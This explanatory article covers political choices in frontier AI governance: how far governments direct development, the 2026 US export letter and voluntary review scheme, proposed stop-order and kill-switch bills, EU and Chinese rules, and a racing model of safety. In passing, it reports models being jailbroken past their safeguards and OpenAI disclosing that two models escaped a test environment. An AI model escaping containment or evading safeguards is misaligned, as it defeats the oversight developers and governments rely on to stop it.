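# Political choices in AI development: which developer to favour and how far governments should be involved

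## The two choices and who makes them

Two political choices recur in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is how far governments should direct the development of the most capable AI systems. Answers range from leaving the companies alone, through testing and licensing their products, to taking the companies over. The second is whether anyone should favour one AI developer over its rivals. Engineers weighing job offers face this choice, as do defence ministries awarding contracts. People combine their answers freely, so those who want strict rules and those who want none may each care a great deal about which company wins, or not at all.

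### Frontier models and their developers

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings called weights. A developer adjusts the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company or project that trains such models. There are few frontier developers because training takes huge quantities of specialised chips and electricity.

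Lawmakers needed a more precise threshold and based it on computing power. California defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later adjustments, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ figure. No model on the market had reached it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, and Maldonado cites a projection that more than 200 will have passed it by 2030.

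Some capable models also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6% of the computing power set by California's threshold. The model, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in December 2026. Which of the first two is ahead depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score of any public model on 3 December in a comparison by Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) tested models on 206 hard tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 came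 second with 16.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other developer, got 10.9%. The top two would have scored higher without the safety filters that block some biology and hacking tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*, notes that the same two models lead Epoch's index, though neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Meta is not far behind. In September the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Meta's best model at 48, against 53 for the leaders.

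Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Chinese companies lead this group. Raschka measured how far each open model trailed closed ones by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Using other measures, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. All of these estimates compare only public models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

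Leads at the top are also short. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 headed Epoch's index for roughly a year from March 2023, but the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. Someone who backs the leader in December may be backing the runner-up by spring. A developer that spends an extra season on safety tests can likewise lose its place. This is why people worry about racing, which means cutting safety work or shortening delays to reach a capability before a rival.

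### The four harms

Most of the arguments come back to four things that could go wrong.

Loss of control means that AI systems act towards ends nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. It can happen without malice if a developer does not understand well enough what it has built. Misuse means that a person deliberately does damage with a model that works as designed. The standard example is from 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Mythos so good at finding flaws in software that it kept the model from the general public. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that look after critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

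Theft here means copying the weights. The thief gets the model without paying to train it, and can try to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A thief who was several months behind would catch up immediately. Open-weight models don't need to be stolen because their weights are already public, which also means nobody can recall them.

Power concentration means a small group gains influence that others can no longer check. People disagree mainly about which group to fear. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with "oligarchs". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts small, passive public shareholdings but warns that a badly designed government takeover could turn AI into a tool of surveillance or ideological control.

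The law so far deals with some of these harms much more directly than others. According to The National Law Review, California's lawmakers defined a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The European Union's code of practice, in Maldonado's summary, covers loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The slow concentration of power in a few hands does not fit well into either set of risks.

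A measure that reduces one harm can increase another. Suppose a government moved all frontier work into one guarded site. That would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check what the people inside were doing. Much of the disagreement over both political choices is about the sign of an effect, meaning whether a measure makes things better or worse overall. This is harder to settle than a disagreement about the size of the effect.

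### More than what, and ahead of whom

Government involvement is any way in which a state shapes AI development, whether through ownership, licensing, testing, purchasing, funding or restriction. Whether a policy counts as more involvement depends on what a country's government already does. According to The Cairo Review, as of mid-2026 American developers could choose whether to show the federal government a new model before release, while Chinese developers already had to file and register theirs. Compulsory registration would therefore greatly increase government involvement in the United States but leave it unchanged in China.

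The same person can also seem to be for or against government involvement, depending on whom they are compared with. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, rejects nationalisation but wants the state to act as a referee and to run "sandboxes" in which companies can try out new tools. That is less government involvement than Ackerman wants, but it seems to be more than the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports.

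People who agree on every fact about a modest law can also sincerely disagree about whether it means more government or less, because they compare it with rules from different times. An opponent may be comparing it with today's rules, and a supporter with the harsher rules that frightened legislators would pass after an accident.

Favouring a developer means using money, work, purchases, votes or public power to improve its position relative to its rivals. A tax credit that every developer can claim on equal terms favours none of them. A penalty on one developer helps all its rivals, even if the official who imposed it did not intend to. An engineer who leaves a developer for a direct rival helps that rival in particular, unlike one who leaves for a university. Favouring a developer does not imply approving of it. Someone who thinks every frontier developer is reckless may still prefer that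 the least reckless one stay ahead, and that preference depends on who would take its place.

### Who chooses, and with what

Many people share in making each choice, and most of them can influence one choice much more than the other.

| Who chooses | Lever on how far the state directs | Lever on which developer gets ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Pass, change or repeal laws; vote public money | Set thresholds and exemptions that catch some developers and spare others |
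| Agencies as regulators | Test models, demand reports, restrict releases | Enforce evenly or unevenly |
| Agencies as buyers | Write conditions of use into contracts | Award or withhold contracts |
| Investors | Lobby; welcome or resist a public shareholding | Supply or refuse capital |
| Donors | Pay for campaigns and policy research | Fund a non-profit developer, or a company's critics |
| Employees | Go to work for a public testing body; speak out | Choose an employer; refuse particular projects |
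| Customers | Very little | Buy, switch, or run an open-weight model themselves |
| Voters | Elect legislators and heads of government | Only through the people they elect |

Legislators have the widest reach, and the details of a bill matter more than its label. Under *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives from the Office of Rep. Trahan, licensed outside reviewers would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. This is very different from what licensing usually means in this debate, which is that nobody may train or release a model without official permission.

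A government agency can achieve a lot as a customer without any new law. Early in 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic fell out over military use of the company's models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and The Cairo Review describes the question as whether a supplier may veto lawful uses. One government can be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, but Kalash doubts that it can do so credibly unless it keeps the roles firmly separate.

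Customers have gained bargaining power because they can now switch to open models that perform almost as well as closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives composite scores that show the change. In the early days, the open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

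Cloud companies also have some influence over these choices, though people rarely count them as political actors. They rent out the computers that many frontier models run on. In 2026 Amazon's cloud division reportedly told US officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the government then temporarily restricted access to the model. The Cairo Review describes such firms as becoming something close to regulators.

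### Three questions that people run together

"Should the government take over AI?" contains three questions: how much the state directs AI development, how many frontier projects there are, and whose project leads.

Some terms help distinguish the two choices. Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership and control of a developer. In soft nationalisation, the owners stay private, but the state gains much of the control through other means, such as contracts, security rules and access to chips. Centralisation means merging several frontier projects into one, which either a state or a private body may run. The degree of state direction can vary in all of these arrangements. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to a growing number of hybrid arrangements that mix public and private resources and fit neither "state" nor "market".

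Four simple cases show that the amount of direction and the number of projects can vary separately.

The number of frontier AI projects in a country and the amount of state direction over them can vary independently. If several firms each need a permit before they train or release a frontier model, much as a drug maker needs approval for a medicine, the state directs a great deal but there are still several projects. If one company has bought up or outcompeted all the others and no AI law binds it, the result is an unregulated private monopoly, which is completely centralised with hardly any state involvement. A single state project that brings together the country's best researchers and chips is just as centralised as the monopoly, but under full state direction.

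The last case is several lightly regulated firms, and California's rules come fairly close to it. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report with the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way for users to contact the developer. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but nobody has to approve the model.

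None of the four cases determines whose project leads. Among licensed firms, the leader could be the most careful or the least, and the permit system would work the same way. A monopoly or a state project has no rival at home but may have one abroad. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every frontier model had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If the US government merged all the American projects, other countries would still have their own, and the question would become which country leads instead of which company.

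To "nationalise" AI need not mean creating one big national project, but many people hear the word that way, which causes much of the confusion. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* calls for a programme that the US government would fund and direct, so that AI development is no longer left exclusively to private companies. The companies could carry on beside it, in which case the state would own a frontier project and there would be one more project than before.

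## What it means for a government to be more involved

A government can become more involved in AI by funding public AI or by regulating private developers, and a person can sensibly support one while opposing the other. The public AI programme that Schneier on Security calls for would cost the US government a great deal of money but give officials no new say over what Anthropic or Google may release. A licensing law would let officials block the release of any developer's models, at little cost and without building any public AI.

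A government can be involved in AI development in several separate ways, and considering each one is more useful than measuring involvement on a single scale. In June 2026 the US government intervened very forcefully in one of these ways, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming another.

### Seven levers

Information rights let officials or the public learn what a developer knows, such as its test results, accidents and the names of its owners. California's frontier law consists mostly of such rights. They require few resources, but officials learn only what the developer has found out and chosen to report honestly. The rights also don't give officials the power to act on a danger they learn about.

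Testing lets officials examine AI models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. Good testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power. A bad result changes nothing unless the developer responds to it or officials have another power they can use.

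Licensing makes developers wait for permission, so a slow or undecided official holds up every release. Stop orders, which let officials halt a model already in training or in use, are a weaker power because the developer can carry on until officials act.

Export controls limit which foreigners may get chips, model weights or access to a model. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so these controls can affect a developer's own staff and its customers at home.

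A government can write conditions into its purchasing contracts, and developers that want the money will accept them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to vet AI models before awarding contracts for them. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore such conditions. A government can also use its purchasing power against a developer, as when the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026.

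Funding pays for research, chips or security work that companies would not have paid for themselves, and it forbids nothing.

Government ownership can range from a small non-voting stake to a whole company. A government with 5% of the shares and no board seat collects dividends but has less influence over a model's release than a regulator with no shares.

These levers can strengthen one another. A voluntary test is much harder for a developer to decline when a government contract depends on it. TechTarget questioned whether the voluntary review in the executive order of June 2026 would really be voluntary for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts.

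### Nationalisation, soft nationalisation and licensing

Suppose a government wants a developer to hold back a new model for six months while engineers fix a security hole. If the state has nationalised the developer, a minister can tell the managers to wait. Under a licensing law, the licensing office refuses permission until the engineers fix the hole. Under soft nationalisation, officials might hint that a defence contract is at risk, cite the security rules that come with access to government data, and mention possible export restrictions. The company will probably wait in all three cases.

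The arrangements differ more when the government wants the developer to do something. Suppose it wants the company to close its consumer chatbot and move its best researchers to codebreaking. A government that owns the company can order this, but a licensing office can only refuse permission. Under soft nationalisation, the government might get much of what it wants through contracts and pressure, but the company could still bargain, or refuse if it was willing to accept the consequences.

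Licensing is a single means of government control, while soft nationalisation involves several. Nobody has found a sharp line between soft nationalisation and heavy regulation, but a rough test is whether officials can get a developer to do things it would rather not do, as well as stop it from doing what it wants.

Some people expect the United States to drift into soft nationalisation, in which the government gradually adds controls over AI developers and takes ownership only as a last resort. They think officials will want more control as AI becomes more important to military power, but that buying the developers outright would be very hard. Google's AI work is difficult to separate from the rest of the company, shareholders would fight a takeover, and American politicians have generally preferred private competition. On this view, officials can also get most of what they want without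 owning a developer. Their main aims are to prevent theft of the weights, keep hostile states from using the models, and get the best systems for the armed forces. To achieve these, they can vet a developer's staff and customers, set its security rules, limit what its researchers publish, or place observers inside the company.

The premise that a takeover would be too hard is the easiest to attack, because it treats AI as an ordinary industry. A government that believed its survival depended on superintelligent AI would probably find the money and the legal powers. If so, the chance of full nationalisation depends less on share prices than on how frightened officials become. People who expect the gradual path can reply that fear takes time to spread through a government and that officials would try lesser measures in the meantime.

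Control without ownership is also harder for outsiders to see than a takeover. A government can apply pressure through contracts and private letters without the law, budget and date that a takeover needs, so outsiders may not know how much control it has. This problem came up repeatedly in the United States in 2026.

### The American record of 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary scheme based on those tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days' access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who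 receive it early.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. Agencies had first wanted more than 30 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a rejected draft from May that allowed up to 90 days.

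In other parts of the order, the president told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also had the budget office look for existing grant money that could go to people building AI to find software flaws. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

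Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was switching off its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving a government order to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get past the safeguards that stop them from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and also found in other companies' models.

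The government did not publish the order, so outsiders had to infer its legal basis. According to Just Security, the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because media reports named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the official who issued the order. Under this act, the Commerce Department can send a company a private notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly often to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) also describes the order to Anthropic as an is-informed letter, and as the first direct use of US export controls on a model's weights.

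This letter was far broader than the earlier ones. According to Just Security, it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no easy way to tell American users from foreign ones, which is presumably why it cut off everyone, including Americans. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that both models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June.

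While the two models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events in detail.

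The agencies then finished the voluntary framework that the president had ordered. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework had met its deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no change on 10 September. More than a month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could still not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

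### When a voluntary scheme becomes a licence

Critics on the right and the left concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the June order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had predicted this when the president signed the order and saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Conner reached the same conclusion in an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

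Conner concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps together had that effect. Officials showed that they could take a model off the market overnight. A rival developer then held back its own model at their request and waited for their approval. Any developer would understand from this that declining a "voluntary" review might be very expensive. In Conner's view, the president now acts as a licensing office, deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it.

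The opposite answer starts from the order's text, which does not require developers to show a model to the government before releasing it and sets no penalty for those who do not. Under a real licensing law, an unlicensed release would be an offence even if officials had no objection to the model. The Commerce Department's power to send is-informed letters also dates from 2018, so the voluntary scheme neither created nor expanded it.

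The June letter did not breach the order either. The disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to what "this section" authorises. Section 5(a) preserves the authority agencies already have by law, which would include the Commerce Department's authority over exports. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore could not sue to make officials honour the disclaimer, which makes it much weaker than many readers probably assumed.

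American courts sometimes find a government scheme coercive even when it is described as voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. The commission wrote to distributors about titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and the distributors pulled the books. The Court treated this as censorship because the distributors had not cooperated voluntarily. A developer could argue that a request from officials is also coercive when the same government has just shut down a competitor's product.

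That argument holds only if releasing a model counts as protected speech, which is uncertain. What people write with a model's help has a good claim to protection, and a published algorithm may too. The weights have a weaker claim because they are a vast table of numbers that no person composed. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks courts will decide the issues that the June controls raised. Ball wants lawyers to find the best cases for treating frontier AI as expression, and he asks who outside the companies would be entitled to sue. He expects some people in AI safety to object that a victory might endanger mild regulation as well as harsh regulation.

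The label also matters in law because, if the scheme is really a licence, the president probably needed Congress to create it. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to authorise an agency clearly before the agency takes charge of something of vast economic and political importance. Congress has passed no statute for licensing AI models, so an administration has a good legal reason to keep calling its scheme voluntary, however it works in practice.

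Of the two June episodes, the delay of GPT-5.6 supports the critics better than the letter to Anthropic. The letter shows that officials can stop a model after its release. It does not show that they punish developers for skipping a review, because the review scheme did not exist until August and the reported concern was about jailbreaks. OpenAI, by contrast, had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 and then waited 12 days for clearance. But the delay was short, and OpenAI agreed to it at a time when its main rival was in serious trouble with the same government. The decisive case would be a developer that released a covered model without offering it for review. The scheme would be voluntary in practice if that developer faced no consequences, but not if it received an export letter the next day.

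Even if the critics are right, the system lacks much of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable for applicants: public criteria, an expected decision date and a right to appeal. Conner points out that no public rule would prevent an administration from making one political party a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaving out the other. Just Security argues that the government could end much of the speculation by publishing guidance on what danger it saw in Anthropic's models and how a company should remove it. Without a broader set of safety rules, however, the department may be able to act only through private letters to individual companies.

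### What Congress and the companies have proposed

Congress could replace the letters with a law. On 2 June, the day the president signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a discussion draft ready, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They circulated it to get comments before introducing a bill. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft is 269 pages long and covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. Members of both parties supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours.

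The draft bill relies mainly on information rights and testing. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers would publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models and report accidents to CAISI, and CAISI would license private organisations to audit developers. A violation could cost $1 million. Some in the industry objected to the audits and the data-sharing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier rules as the part of the bill that matters most to many developers.

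Obernolte and Trahan turned those rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that it grew out of the larger draft. Duties under the bill increase with a developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

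- Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. It would also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it keeps to the plan.
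- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough.

An auditor can report that a company complied with its plan even if the plan is bad, whereas the licensed outside organisation has to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not tone down the findings first. The bill also covers models that a developer uses only internally, and large developers would send the department a summary of the risks from those models about every three months.

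One clause in the bill requires large developers to register but gives officials no chance to approve their models. It resembles licensing in that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, according to the bill's text from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

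The bill's strongest power is a stop order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by much the same casualties and damage as California's law. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

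These orders would be more intrusive than the letter of 12 June in some ways and less in others. They could stop training inside a company's own buildings, which an export rule aimed at foreigners does only by accident, and even a provisional order could last longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. But the Secretary would have to give reasons and state what the developer must do to have the order lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. The orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a secret letter on those grounds would become unlawful, although officials might still try one on other national security grounds. This part of the bill could therefore win support from people who fear reckless developers as well as those who fear arbitrary officials.

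Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Requiring developers to keep this ability is useful because an order to stop a model accomplishes little if the developer cannot carry it out.

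Other proposals come closer to licensing. A 2025 Senate bill, covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, goes further. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Mills reports that another bill with compulsory requirements, the American AI Security Act, appeared on 18 September.

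None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills came out of committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The president opposes federal legislation. In early December the Future of Life Institute wrote that there was still no federal law requiring anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release.

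The developers have mostly offered to disclose more and to let outsiders check their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress in 2025 to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, as Biometric Update reports. That would give the government a right to information but no power to block a release. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised independent audits, internal controls that monitor what their models can do, and a committee of independent board members to review progress. The president called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, so officials gained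 no new power over a company that breaks its promise.

### European and Chinese practice

The European Union has the power to intervene but does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

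A developer may still put a model on the European market without waiting for approval, so the Act's strongest power is closer to the FRONTIER Act's stop orders than to a licence, though it has no 45-day or 90-day limit. The Act may not cover a dangerous model that a developer keeps to itself, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers such models.

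China requires companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023, and it fits the Cairo Review's account of compulsory filing and registration. To prepare under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should not answer. Much of this testing concerns political content, so a model could pass easily and still be good at designing weapons.

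Formally, a filing is a notification, much as the American review is formally an offer. In practice, officials can send a model back for changes, and a company that launched without completing the process would be taking a serious risk. The scheme therefore works much like a licence for public services. The Measures exempt models that are not offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a frontier model and use it internally without completing this filing. Apart from the filing scheme, the state finances the domestic chip industry on a very large scale, and local-government funds own stakes in some developers.

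The table places each case on the levers. A dash means that the measure leaves the lever alone.

| Measure | Information | Testing | Licence or stop order | Export control | Purchasing, funding, ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 and August framework (US) | Voluntary | Classified hacking tests; up to 30 days' access, voluntary | Disclaimed; critics see a licence in practice | – | Some existing grants; help for hospitals, banks and utilities |
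| Letter of 12 June (US, lifted 30 June) | – | – | Stopped two models for everyone in effect | Licence for access by any foreigner | – |
| Joint Commitment (US) | Reports to a company's own board | Independent audits, unenforced | – | – | – |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety and accident reports | Licensed private auditors | – | – | Parts on workforce and research |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model, incident and risk reports; registration | Yearly audits; licensed reviewers for the very largest | Stop orders of 45 or 90 days | Not usable as a substitute for a stop order | – |
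| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | – | – | Emergency orders; developers must keep a working switch | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory | Commission may test | Commission may restrict or recall | – | – |
| China | Compulsory filing | Assessment before public launch | Close to a licence for public services | – | Chip funding; local-government stakes in some developers |

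## Would government rules make development safer? The argument from racing

Many people who want binding rules for frontier AI make a four-step argument based on the race between developers. First, a developer gains on its competitors by cutting safety work. Second, no developer can stop doing this alone, because it would fall behind the others. Third, a state can bind all of them at once, so that none loses its place by being careful. Fourth, the state would do this competently, requiring work that reduces the danger.

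People inside the industry have publicly accepted the two steps about companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two steps about governments are much more controversial.

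### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the claims about companies into a small mathematical game. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

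A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it slows down too much the second team will undercut it. The second team has two options once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*:

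- It can stand aside. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, so the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability it must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so it expects about *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is the better option when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* and no further. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

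*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams with public capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The second team's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it stands aside (0.25 × 0.2) or overtakes (0.25 − 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins, but it has had to give up most of its precautions to avoid being overtaken.

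In the model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams takes every precaution, because no team behind it finds overtaking worthwhile. Teams gain from cutting safety only when the race is close and they badly want to beat each other. This is less bleak than Axios's description of the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does.

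Halving enmity to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5 without a regulator. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by developers to share any extreme profits. A team that expects a share of the winner's profits has less reason to mind losing.

When capabilities are public, having more teams makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a two in three chance of disaster with two teams and a five in six chance with five.

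Knowledge of capabilities also adds danger. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would be one in two. This is a problem for laws that require developers to publish what their models can do, since such reports also show each company how close its rivals are. However, a newer model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that secrecy is harmful. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Theory alone does not settle whether publishing capabilities helps.

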